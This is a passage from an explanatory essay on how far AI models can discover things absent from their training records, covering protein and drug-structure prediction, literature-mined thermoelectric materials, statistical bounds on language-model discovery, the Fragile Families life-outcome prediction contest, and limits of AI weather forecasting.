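Much of the progress since 2021 has come from computing. Many proteins work only when joined to others in complexes. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that researchers added almost two million predicted complexes to the AlphaFold database in 2026. More processing power and faster software for finding related proteins made this possible.

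Newer models can also work without an alignment. In May 2026, the research institute Biohub released ESMFold2 (Biohub, 2026). It uses a *protein language model*, which learned from about 2.8 billion sequences by predicting their amino acids, much as a chatbot learns from text. Biohub used ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion structures. Tamarind Bio's *ESMFold2 and ESM-C* reports that ESMFold2 correctly predicts 71% of protein–protein complexes from a single sequence and 77% with alignments.

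These models still depend on related sequences. They learn patterns from them during training and store those patterns in their parameters, whereas AlphaFold 2 looks up related sequences for each prediction. A protein unlike anything in the databases would probably be hard for both. Martin Steinegger, who helped to build AlphaFold's sequence data, said his biggest question about the new model was how well it handles such proteins (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). His team had found the first ESMFold rather poor at unusual structures. If a protein has relatives that nobody has sequenced, finding them would help more than reanalysing the sequences already in the databases.

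### Drugs unlike anything in the training data

Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. Newer programs called *co-folding models*, including AlphaFold 3 and the open model Boltz-2, predict the structure of the protein and the drug together. This is harder than predicting the protein alone because evolution leaves no record of how a protein binds a newly made molecule. Sequence alignments therefore can't show where the two touch, and the models depend more on complexes that laboratories have already measured.

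Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested this with Runs N' Poses, a set of 2,600 protein–drug complexes that became public after the models' training data ended. According to PREreview, which publishes reviews of preprints, accuracy declined significantly as the complexes became less like the training data. *Pearl* (2025) describes a typical failure. Two models, Pearl and Boltz-2, predicted where a drug-like molecule would sit on an enzyme of the virus that causes Covid-19. Both placed it in a part of the pocket that similar molecules occupied in the training data, but its real position was in a part that was not occupied in either model's training data.

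Predictions of how tightly a drug binds have a similar weakness. *MIRAGE* (2026) scores them by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The co-folding models together scored 0.588. A crude method that gave every drug the average binding strength recorded for its target's protein family scored 0.564. Another program scored at least 0.637, though it was given only the protein and so had no information about how a particular drug fits. When *MIRAGE* tested that program on protein families missing from its training data, its score fell to between 0.248 and 0.330, so much of the apparent skill came from recognizing the family.

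In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, announced a system called IsoDDE. The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap* reports that it doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on complexes very different from the training data. Dubach gives the figures as 50% for IsoDDE and roughly 23% for AlphaFold 3. This suggests that AlphaFold 3 had not used everything in the existing records, but IsoDDE is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from better analysis rather than extra data. New measurements do help. Walters's *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* reports that another model, Pearl, improved significantly when researchers gave it measured structures related to the problem.

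### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins have more than one stable shape. One end of the bacterial protein RfaH is a bundle of helices, but it refolds into sheets when the protein attaches to a particular stretch of DNA and the enzyme that copies it. Lee and Porter estimate that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch in this way. The shape of these proteins depends on their surroundings as well as their sequence.

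Some proteins switch between two shapes, and AlphaFold usually finds only one of them. Researchers generated about 300,000 structures for 92 switching proteins whose second shape had been in the training data, and recovered that shape in only 35% of cases. When the second shape had not been in the training data, they recovered it for one in seven proteins. AlphaFold 2 and 3 also predict that pro-interleukin-18, a human immune protein, has the same shape as the finished interleukin-18 that cells cut from it. Its actual shape is substantially different, and the training data contained nothing like it.

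Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, tested whether the successes came from memory. They ran a version of the AlphaFold 2 network trained without second shapes on eight switching proteins. The original AlphaFold 2 gets both shapes right for seven of them. The retrained network generated 1,300 to 4,300 structures per protein but found only one second shape it had not seen in training. It also produced wrong structures with equal or greater confidence.

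Memory is the simplest explanation, but the retrained network had also learned from fewer structures, so it may have missed some general principle. Schafer and Porter think this unlikely, because it had learned from more than 50,000 structures and Ahdritz and colleagues had found 10,000 nearly enough. Schafer and Porter acknowledge that the best test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except these second shapes, which would take a lot of computing. Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues disagree with them more broadly, arguing that small groups of similar sequences contain evidence of the second shape and that AlphaFold 2 uses it.

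The alignments do sometimes contain such evidence, as Lee and Porter accept, so better analysis might find some of the missing shapes. Physical simulation is another option, but proteins often take seconds or longer to switch shape, which is far too long to simulate in full. So far, simulations have explored only the path between two shapes that researchers already knew.

Even a protein with one main shape moves among slightly different arrangements. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) sampled the range of shapes that Boltz-2 produces, including rare ones. The movements were physically reasonable, but the model favoured shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. Those structures record the arrangement that was stable enough to crystallise, and more computing can't show how often the protein takes the others.

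### Single mutations

Changing one amino acid can cause a disease or ruin a drug, but it barely changes the alignment, so the network has almost the same evidence for both versions. Schafer and Porter tested the retrained network on GB98, an engineered protein with only one known shape, and on a version with a different 25th amino acid, which switches between two shapes. The network predicted both shapes for both versions.

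A July 2026 study by George Makhatadze found that AlphaFold 2 and a similar program produced implausible structures for altered sequences. All the programs he tested overestimated their accuracy and handled electrically charged amino acids badly. He recommends checking predictions with physical simulations, which more computing would make easier. But he told Technology Networks in *Blind Spots Revealed in AI Tools for Protein Structure Prediction* that the models don't yet have enough of the right kind of data.

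The archive of structures mostly contains proteins that fold well, since unstable proteins rarely form crystals. It therefore has little information about which mutations make a protein unstable. Lee and Porter suggest filling this gap with large-scale measurements of stability. In 2023 Kotaro Tsuboyama and colleagues published about 776,000 such measurements, using a method that can test up to 900,000 small proteins in a week.

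## Predicting new materials and DNA sequences from old records

AlphaFold 2 learned from a large public archive of measured structures. Most fields have no such archive. Much of what chemists know about materials is scattered through journal articles. In 2019, a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tested how much a program could learn from the text of those articles alone.

### Word statistics and thermoelectric materials

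In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) looked for *thermoelectrics*, materials that produce electricity when one side is hotter than the other. They collected about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018 and used the 1.5 million about inorganic materials to train Word2vec, a simple network that learns to predict which words appear near a given word. Training gives each word a list of 200 numbers, its *embedding*, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Nobody taught the program any chemistry, and it treated a formula such as Bi₂Te₃ as just another word.

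The researchers then ranked formulas by how closely their embeddings matched that of the word "thermoelectric". Some ranked high although no abstract had described them as thermoelectrics. For example, CsAgGa₂Se₄ tended to appear near words such as "chalcogenide" (a compound of sulphur, selenium or tellurium), "band gap" and "photovoltaic", which are also common in work on good thermoelectrics. As in Swanson's work on fish oil, intermediate terms provide the connection, but the program uses a great many of them at once.

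In one test, the researchers compared the ranking with power factors they had calculated for thousands of compounds. A power factor measures how much electrical power a thermoelectric can produce. No abstract had linked 7,663 of the compounds with thermoelectricity. Of these, the ten that the program ranked highest had an average power factor of 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all 7,663 and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. The program never saw the calculations, so this is good evidence that the abstracts contained information about a physical property.

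In the other main test, the researchers compared the program's predictions with later research. They trained 18 versions of the program, each on abstracts published before a different year from 2001 to 2018, and took the top 50 predictions of each. Within five years, these materials were about eight times as likely as random materials from the same abstracts to have been studied as thermoelectrics. CuGaTe₂ was one of the top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009. Another group reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and it became one of the best known. Researchers suggested two more of the five as good thermoelectrics eight or nine years after the program would first have listed them. Nobody had studied the other two by 2018.

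Of the first 150 predictions from the complete collection, 48 weren't new. The researchers searched by hand and found that these materials had already appeared as thermoelectrics in papers they hadn't collected. Like the Erdős solutions that GPT-5 found, these answers had already been stated.

### Predicting what scientists will study

Anubhav Jain, who helped to supervise the study, said in Berkeley Lab's announcement that the method could find things people should study but haven't. But the historical test, like similar tests of literature-based discovery, counted any later mention of a material alongside a thermoelectric keyword as a hit, even if the material turned out to be a poor thermoelectric. A program could therefore do well on the test by predicting which materials would next attract scientists' attention.

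In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) repeated the Berkeley experiment exactly, then built a rival program that used only the materials, properties and authors that appeared together in each paper. The program took random walks, for example from a property to a paper about it, then to one of the paper's authors, then to a material in another of that author's papers. Materials it reached often were ones that experts on the property were likely to come across. Using papers published before 2001, it predicted later discoveries about twice as precisely as the Berkeley method. Part of the gain came from dropping vague words, since a version that ignored authors also did better than the Berkeley method.

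The program also used the walks to rank scientists by how likely they were to discover a thermoelectric. Of the top 50, 40% did so within a year.

Sourati and Evans also tried the method on treatments for Covid-19, counting a prediction as correct if researchers began a clinical trial of it. By the end of 2020, trials had begun for 36% to 38% of the program's choices, compared with 10% of the text method's. A trial shows that experts thought a treatment was worth testing, not that it works.

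Predicting experts' next steps may bring discoveries forward, but it adds little that they wouldn't have found themselves. Sourati and Evans therefore reversed the program to look for materials that seemed promising from the text but that few experts on the property were likely to encounter. They could adjust the program from −1 (imitate the experts) to 1 (avoid them). Just above zero, the share of its predictions that scientists went on to publish fell sharply. But the average quality of the predictions, as estimated by physical calculation, held up until about 0.4, and for thermoelectrics it rose. If these estimates are right, old papers point to good materials that nobody is about to test. But the estimates are theoretical, and Sourati and Evans made none of the materials.

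Researchers have since replaced Word2vec with language models and added measurements to the text. Word2vec gives each word one fixed embedding, while a language model's embedding also depends on the sentence around the word, as *14 examples of how LLMs can transform materials science and chemistry* explains. *Large Language Model Assisted Discovery of Optimal Dopants for Enhanced Thermoelectric Performance* (2026) describes a network that starts from a language model's embedding of a formula and learns to predict the material's measured performance at a given temperature. Text alone still helps to narrow down a long list of candidate materials. According to *Iterative Corpus Refinement for Materials Property Prediction Based on Scientific Texts* (2025), a program that used a selection of papers identified good catalysts at least as well as programs that used all of them.

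The original Berkeley rankings were also less stable than they looked, because they depended on which formulas lay closest to one word. Radaković, Batalović and Novaković (2026), in *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design*, trained embeddings separately on papers from physics, chemistry and materials science, and found that the words closest to a given term differed substantially between the three. Predictions of how stable a compound would be hardly changed, so the embeddings still carried chemical information.

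### Facts seen exactly once

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) addresses how many discoveries a body of records could yield, which none of the work above estimates. It uses a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 200 sightings, and 30 of them are of species that appear in the notebook only once. To estimate the chance that the next bird will be a new species, we can check whether each sighting's species appears among the other 199. It doesn't for 30 of the 200 sightings, so the estimate is about 15%. Statisticians call the chance that the next sighting will be a new species the *missing mass*.

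In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied the idea to language models. They considered facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as the year a novel came out. If 15% of the statements in the training text are facts that appear only once, then about 15% of the statements in further text of the same kind would be new to the model. A *calibrated* model, whose probabilities match how often things appear in such text, must give about 15% of its probability to statements it hasn't seen. Wrong dates vastly outnumber right ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it produces will be false. Kalai and Vempala concluded that a calibrated model must make false statements at about this rate.

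They assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which leaves practically no room for discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues replace this assumption with three bands. The *observed* band contains the statements in the training data. The *candidate* band contains unseen statements that the data make reasonably probable but don't prove, like the supported answers of earlier sections. The *arbitrary* band contains all other statements, almost all of which are false.

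A model can make discoveries only by producing statements from the candidate band, and some of those will be false. If γ is the average probability that the candidates it produces are true, then

false guesses per discovery = (1 − γ) / γ.

If each candidate has a one-in-two chance of being true, we should expect one false guess per discovery. If the chance is one in ten, we should expect nine. Statements from the arbitrary band raise this number. If they make up a quarter of a model's new statements, then 100 new statements include 75 candidates. With a one-in-ten chance for each candidate, we should expect 7.5 true statements and 92.5 false ones, or about twelve false guesses per discovery.

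This ratio doesn't depend on how the model works, because the probabilities are the ones the training data justify. A better reasoner could avoid the arbitrary band and choose the most probable candidates, but if the best of them has a one-in-two chance, it should still expect at least one false guess per discovery. The limit doesn't apply to answers that the data entail, which have a probability of 1. In mathematics, Lean can also reject false guesses with very little computation.

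Uzunoglu and colleagues also derive a ceiling and a floor for the share of a model's output that consists of discoveries. Leaving out small corrections for sample size, they are

ceiling = β(μ + *c*),

floor = α(1 − ρ)(μ − *c*).

μ is the share of training examples that contain a fact seen only once, and *c* measures how badly calibrated the model is. The candidates' probabilities range from α to β, and ρ is the share of the model's new statements that come from the arbitrary band. With μ at 20%, *c* at 2%, α at 0.1, β at 0.5 and ρ at 0.25, the ceiling is 11% and the floor is about 1.4%. That range is wide, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate. The formulas are more useful for their testable prediction that discoveries should increase with the share of facts seen once.

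### Tests on materials and DNA

To test this, they gave two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, extra training on materials from a public database as it stood in November 2024. Each question listed the elements in a material, some of its properties, and the positions of its atoms, but not which element was at each position. The model had to give the exact formula. The test used formulas that first appeared in the database's September 2025 version, after both models' training cutoffs.

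The researchers counted a combination of elements as a fact seen once if only one training example contained it. They varied the share of such examples from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of examples the same. The first training stage used 10,000 examples, and the second used 4,000 with step-by-step reasoning that Claude Opus 5 had written with access to the correct answers. With 16 attempts per question, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the new formulas at a share of 0%, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%. Without the atoms' positions, its results were lower but rose by about as much, from 13.9% to 20.6%. The other model also improved as the share rose.

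These success rates are hard to judge because the clues leave very different numbers of possible answers. One training question gave three elements and the positions of eight atoms. There are only 21 ways to divide eight atoms among three elements, so 16 different guesses would probably include the right one. Another question gave five elements and 36 atoms, which allows 52,360 combinations. Given only the list of elements, the model trained at a share of 100% produced about 13.7 different formulas in its 16 attempts and included the right one 13.9% of the time, or about one match per hundred different formulas.

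Each question in the second task gave a stretch of 200 DNA letters and the measured effect of one small edit on how strongly the stretch switches on a gene in three kinds of human cell. The model had to name the edit. In one example, changing the 100th letter from G to C reduced activity by about a quarter in cells from a nerve tumour and hardly affected blood and liver cells. Such a stretch has 600 possible single-letter substitutions, not counting insertions. In this task, a sequence counted as seen once if no other training sequence shared more than 150 letters with it. Both models again found more of the right answers as the share of such sequences rose.

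Only the recorded answer counted as correct on either task. But several edits might have nearly the same effects in the three kinds of cell. The measurements would then fit more than one answer, and a good suggestion could be marked wrong.

The effect weakened or disappeared under some conditions:

- When the researchers repeated the second stage three or five times on the same examples, calibration got worse as the share of facts seen once rose, and discoveries stayed roughly flat. The formulas predict this, because poor calibration lowers the floor.
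- Training only on DNA gave poor results on materials, whatever the share. Adding DNA sequences seen once to the materials examples generally helped, though not steadily.

Discoveries rose with the share of element combinations that appeared only once, even when every training set contained the same 5,000 combinations, so variety doesn't explain the effect. More reasoning at test time raised overall success but didn't change the trend.

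Discoveries and false guesses rose together for materials that the researchers had held back from the November 2024 database, but not for the materials of September 2025. For the later materials, 98% to 99% of the model's answers were already new at every setting, so extra discoveries replaced false guesses. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to a change in which elements the database contained. The model was still wrong far more often than it was right.

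The researchers' choice of training examples also changed only how much seemed to be left to discover, not how much there actually was. A model that has learned that most answers are new will offer more new answers, so part of the effect may come from the model guessing more often.

### The Novelty Horizon

Another paper concludes that language models can't make discoveries of this kind. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that a language model only learns which words tend to follow others, and so can't reliably do a task that meets any of three conditions:

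1. The answer lies outside the *convex hull* of the training data. If the examples were pins in a board, the hull would be the area inside an elastic band stretched around them.
2. The task needs an understanding of cause and effect that the correlations in the text don't contain.
3. The task concerns things that became known only after the training cutoff.

They maintain that larger models, more data and better prompts can't overcome this limit.

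In one experiment, researchers asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write a program that would generate realistic measurements of a short circuit whose voltage is limited by diodes, which conduct freely only above a certain voltage. The model worked first from the basic voltages and currents, then from the full laboratory procedure. In the real data, voltage and current came from separate sensors with separate errors, so they never matched Ohm's law exactly, and the typical mismatch was about 0.006 ohms. The mismatch in the generated data was about a hundred trillion times smaller because the program calculated one quantity from the others. With the full procedure, the program put all its data in the low-voltage range, where the diodes have little effect.

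These are real mistakes, but they are weak evidence of a permanent limit. Adding a separate random error to each sensor takes a line or two of code, and a student writing a first simulation might forget it too. The experiment covers only one circuit and one generation of models, but the three conditions are used to support a much wider claim.

The first condition depends on how one describes the data. A DNA sequence can be written as a row of yes-or-no entries (is the first letter an A? is it a C?), which makes every sequence a corner of a many-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube lies inside the hull of the other corners, just as one corner of a square lies outside the triangle formed by the other three. Described this way, every unseen sequence is beyond the horizon, including the ones Uzunoglu and colleagues' models got right. Another description might put the same sequences inside the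 hull. Kimuya and colleagues don't fix the description in advance, so a defender could always describe a success as inside the hull. They also hold that better test scores wouldn't show that a model had crossed the horizon without a change in its design, which protects the claim from most evidence against it.

Scientific papers describe experiments in which somebody changed one thing and recorded what happened, so the second condition is wrong to assume that text contains only correlations. The edits in the DNA task are experiments of this kind. The way a model learns doesn't prevent it from learning cause and effect from such reports, though it may do so badly.

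If the third condition means that models can't answer questions about facts that became known later, the materials test contradicts it. The formulas entered the database up to ten months after the training examples, and 72.3% of them had combinations of elements that the training examples didn't contain. If the condition instead means that nobody can extract from old records what they don't contain, it is true, but it applies to people and superintelligences as much as to language models.

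The experiments don't refute a weaker version of the argument. Kimuya and colleagues say that models can't go beyond the horizon *reliably*, and a model that needs 16 attempts to find about a quarter of the answers isn't reliable. They also accept that a model could cross the horizon if it could run physical simulators, build causal models or learn from new results. Agents like those that solved the Navier–Stokes problem already run code, so this concession covers many of the systems people have in mind when they discuss machine discovery.

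### Papers from before and after the cutoff

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) compared how well models handle research published before and after their training cutoffs. It turned 30 neuroscience papers into games in which the player proposes a topic, designs a study, sees the result and decides what to do next. When a proposal doesn't match anything in the paper, the game gives increasingly direct hints. At the end, another model scores the player's conclusions against the paper's and lowers the score for any conclusion whose supporting results the player hasn't seen.

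Five models from 2025 were tested, and none did well. The best, GPT-5, scored about 0.3 out of 1 for its conclusions. All but DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after the models' training cutoffs. Cui takes this as evidence that some of their apparent skill came from remembering stated answers.

That is plausible, but the later papers may have been harder, and the comparison can't separate memory from difficulty. Thirty papers is also a small sample, especially when split into two groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a stated cutoff of September 2025, so few of the papers can have come after it. Cui notes that developers don't always disclose exactly what their models were trained on, and treats the cause of the drop as an open question. A better test would give the same papers to two versions of a model that differed only in their cutoffs.

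Cui also slipped false results into some of the games. Many models did no better than chance at judging these results in isolation, and some did even worse during a game. A model this poor at recognising false results can't be relied on to filter its own guesses.

### Who pays for the tests

A candidate material has to be tested because the data give only a probability that it will work. If one candidate in ten works, and the records can't show which, somebody has to make and measure about ten to find it.

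A model's prediction can match a database record without showing that the material could exist outside a computer. One of the training answers, for example, was CeMg₆B, a compound of cerium, magnesium and boron. According to its database entry, it is 0.37 electronvolts per atom less stable than the other substances its atoms could form. That gap is large enough that chemists might never manage to make the compound.

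Calculation can still make testing cheaper. In an invented example, a laboratory test costs $5,000 and 10 of 100 candidates are good. Testing all of them costs $500,000, or $50,000 for each good material. Suppose a $50 calculation for each candidate passes eight of the good ones and 18 of the 90 bad ones. Calculating for all 100 and testing the 26 that pass costs $135,000, or about $17,000 for each good material found, though it misses two. Radaković and colleagues warn that errors in embeddings can instead raise costs by sending flawed candidates on to expensive experiments.

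The people who pay for guesses often don't pay for the tests. Uzunoglu and colleagues spent about $1,660 on the 12,865 explanations that Claude wrote for their experiments, or 13 cents each. Toyota's research institute funded the Berkeley predictions, but other groups made and measured the materials, for their own reasons and with their own money. In medicine, public funders or drug companies pay for trials, and patients take the risk. Producing ten times as many guesses would cost the people running the model little, but laboratories would have ten times as many candidates to choose from and the same budget for testing them.

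Some predictions may never be tested, because funders pay for tests of things they can use. The two materials from the 2009 list that nobody had studied by 2018 contained mercury, which is toxic, and samarium and indium, which are expensive. They counted as misses in the historical test, although nobody knew whether they were good thermoelectrics.

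## Children's lives and the weather: when rich data do not hold the answer

A laboratory can test a promising material by making it and measuring it, but nobody can check today what grades a nine-year-old will get at fifteen. A forecaster has only what people have already recorded about the child. Sociologists have tested how well an unusually rich set of such records can predict children's outcomes. Weather forecasters also can't measure the future, but they have the great advantage of knowing the equations that govern the atmosphere.

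### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows children born in large American cities around 2000, and deliberately includes a larger share of children with unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed parents when the child was born and again when the child was one, three, five, nine and fifteen. By the time the child was nine, they were also interviewing the child and the teacher. They visited homes, gave vocabulary tests, and recorded heights and weights.

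Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues turned the study into a contest in 2017, before outside researchers could see the data from age fifteen (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). They gave entrants 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. For half of the families, entrants also received six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's average grades, the child's perseverance, eviction, material hardship, whether the main carer had been laid off, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. Entrants had to predict these outcomes for the other families. This was easier than a real forecast, because entrants could learn from children who were already fifteen.

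The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams. They compared each entry with a lazy forecaster who gives every family the average of the training families:

R² = 1 − (sum of the entry's squared errors) / (sum of the lazy forecaster's squared errors).

A perfect entry scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average for every child scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. The 0.19 for grades means that squared errors fell by 19%, so the typical error fell by only 10%. If predicting the average typically missed a child's grades by 0.70 points, the best team missed by 0.63.

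The organisers also tried a simple statistical model with four variables that an expert had chosen. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best entries did only somewhat better than this model, and many did worse.

R² tends to be low for rare events, even when the predictions are useful. About 6% of the training families had experienced eviction. Suppose an entrant knew every family's true risk, and it was 2% for half of them and 10% for the other half. Those predictions would be very useful to social workers but would score only about 0.03, because nine out of ten high-risk families would still keep their homes. Layoffs affected 21% of families and job training 23%, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*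 warns that such differences in how common outcomes are make the scores hard to compare.

### Four explanations for the low scores

Sara McLanahan, who helped run the contest, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables. She thought it was too early to know which. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) adds the possibility that a few thousand families were too few for machine learning. The methods may also have been poor.

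The teams used very different techniques, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best predictions were to the actual outcomes. The teams also tended to fail on the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes. One team's bad choices are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the teams could still have shared a weakness, since they all learned from the same 2,121 families.

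Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate the explanations with a formula:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Among all the children whose families would give identical answers to every question up to age nine, grades at fifteen would still differ. The average squared distance between those grades and the group's average is the *irreducible error*. *Learning error* is the average squared distance between the group's true average and the entrant's prediction. Unmeasured causes and later events add to irreducible error, while small samples and weak methods add to learning error. A perfect reasoner could eliminate all the learning error, but reducing the irreducible error would require more information about each child.

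To find out where the errors came from, the researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They mostly chose children whose grades, on a scale of 1 to 4, had been much higher or lower than the best entry predicted. The lead interviewer didn't know the child's grades.

- Bella's parents had both finished high school and had steady jobs. After the survey at age nine her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school.
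- Charles went to an online school, usually at the dining table under his parents' eyes. In the term that the survey asked about, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The best entry predicted 3.15, and he reported 1.75.
- Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning. The prediction was 3.04 and her grades averaged 3.75.
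- Hennessey, at nine, said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In fact the two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The prediction was 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

These stories show that each kind of missing information exists, but not how much of the prediction error each one causes. People can find a reason for almost any outcome afterwards, and 40 families are too few to estimate each share. The researchers also didn't find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Lola's neighbour mattered to her, for example, but few other children have a neighbour like that.

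Learning error was probably large too. If every variable were a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2^12,942 possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Practically no two families match, so an entrant needs some prior belief about which differences matter. Even with only 1,000 variables, a model that includes each variable and each pair has 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 families. Adding families reduces only learning error, while adding questions reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because there is more to estimate from the same number of families.

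The survey is still useful for answering questions about groups. Researchers can estimate the average grades of children from poorer and richer homes quite accurately, although children within each group differ widely.

### Larger registers and newer models

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues extended the test from six outcomes to 484 in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (October 2026). They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, using standard methods, and prepared the data far more carefully than any entrant had. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

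The exceptions were mostly outcomes that were already fairly settled when the child was nine. Whether the child's parents were married to each other scored 0.63, the child's height 0.62 and household income 0.53. For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height relative to other children at nine did as well as the best of the thousands of models. Outcomes that described only the parents had a median score of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that described only the child.

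Government registers can supply many more cases, since some cover a country's whole population. In 2024 Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a neural network of the kind used in chatbots on Danish records of jobs, income and health, and it predicted early death better than previous methods. Cantrell and colleagues nevertheless say that studies typically find life outcomes hard to predict, and that adding more cases helps less and less.

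*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) describes a contest in the Netherlands that compared the two kinds of data by asking entrants to predict who would have or adopt a child. Births were hard to predict with either kind. But according to Cantrell and colleagues, a small survey led to better predictions than the register, which had millions more records, largely because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

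Newer methods might reduce learning error. Some neural networks train on many different tables before they see the one in question, and others read a life history as text. Cantrell and colleagues didn't test either kind on the Fragile Families data. A superintelligence would also have a much better prior and could probably beat the existing scores. But it would have no way to know from the survey at age nine that Bella's father was about to die.

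### How errors grow in a weather forecast

Meteorologists know the equations that govern the air and have more measurements than any sociologist. Their forecasts still become useless after a couple of weeks, because the atmosphere is chaotic and errors in the starting measurements grow.

Suppose that errors double every day and a half, and that a forecast is worthless once its error is as large as the ordinary variation in the weather. Then

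days of useful forecast = 1.5 × log₂(1 / starting error).

A starting error of 1% takes 6.6 doublings, or about ten days, to grow a hundredfold. Measurements ten times better would cut the starting error to 0.1%, which would take ten doublings, or about fifteen days, to reach the same size, a gain of only five days. A thirty-day forecast would need twenty doublings, and therefore a starting error of about one in a million, ten thousand times smaller than 1%.

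This rough calculation agrees with a 2019 estimate that cutting the present errors in forecasts' starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about fifteen days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites this estimate.

The real limit may be stricter. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storms. If he was right, each tenfold improvement in measurement would lengthen forecasts by less than the one before. Suppose the first adds five days, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and so on. Together they would never add more than ten days, so a forecast that now lasts ten days could never last more than twenty, however good the instruments.

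The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 report, which extrapolated from an early computer model whose errors doubled every five days. More detailed models have since given limits of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

### Whether AI forecasts break the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a network that Google DeepMind trained on records of past weather. They had GraphCast forecast the days following a given time from the weather recorded at that time. Then they compared the forecast with what had happened, traced the errors back through the network, and adjusted the starting values to make the errors smaller. They repeated this over longer and longer periods.

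Adjusting the starting values cut GraphCast's average squared error at ten days by 86% for forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. In a smaller set of forecasts adjusted over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days.

Only someone who already had observations of the next month's weather could therefore have found the improved starting conditions. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such conditions exist, and say that finding them in real time remains an open question. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in the records, so the true state of the atmosphere could have been close to the adjusted one.

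The adjustments could also have worked by cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model. If the adjustments had only brought the conditions closer to the truth, both models should have improved about equally. At four days, GraphCast's error fell by 62% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, and later in the forecast Pangu-Weather gained less. Some of this gap may exist because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data.

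In November 2026, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim) strengthened the doubt. This time, some runs left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. Over ten days, adjusting the start reduced the error by 79%, adjusting the model by 76%, and adjusting both by 80%. A good fit to later weather therefore can't show whether the start or the model was wrong. Correcting the model separately for each day reduced the error by 87%, but this gave it more freedom to fit the particular weather that happened. Vonich and Hakim say the result makes their earlier reading of the thirty-day forecasts more uncertain.

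They also tried keeping a change to the starting conditions only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast as well. GraphCast's gain from the new starting conditions alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. Most of GraphCast's original gain had been specific to GraphCast. The rest may be a real correction to the weather records, although the two models could share some mistakes.

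AI models also seem to lack the fast growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. Vonich and Hakim first suggested that the real atmosphere might be less sensitive to small features than people had thought. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer a different explanation, which is that the training data leave out small, fast movements. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of 24, six, three and one hours. As the step became shorter, tiny errors grew faster, and the period over which forecasts were useful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four more recent models also failed to reproduce the rapid early growth. So the slow growth of errors inside an AI model is poor evidence about the atmosphere, though Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that the older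 physical models aren't a perfect guide either.

None of this work produced a thirty-day forecast from observations available at the time. The two-week limit still roughly holds for real forecasts, and researchers disagree about how far much better measurements could extend it.

### Three reasons why a record may lack an answer

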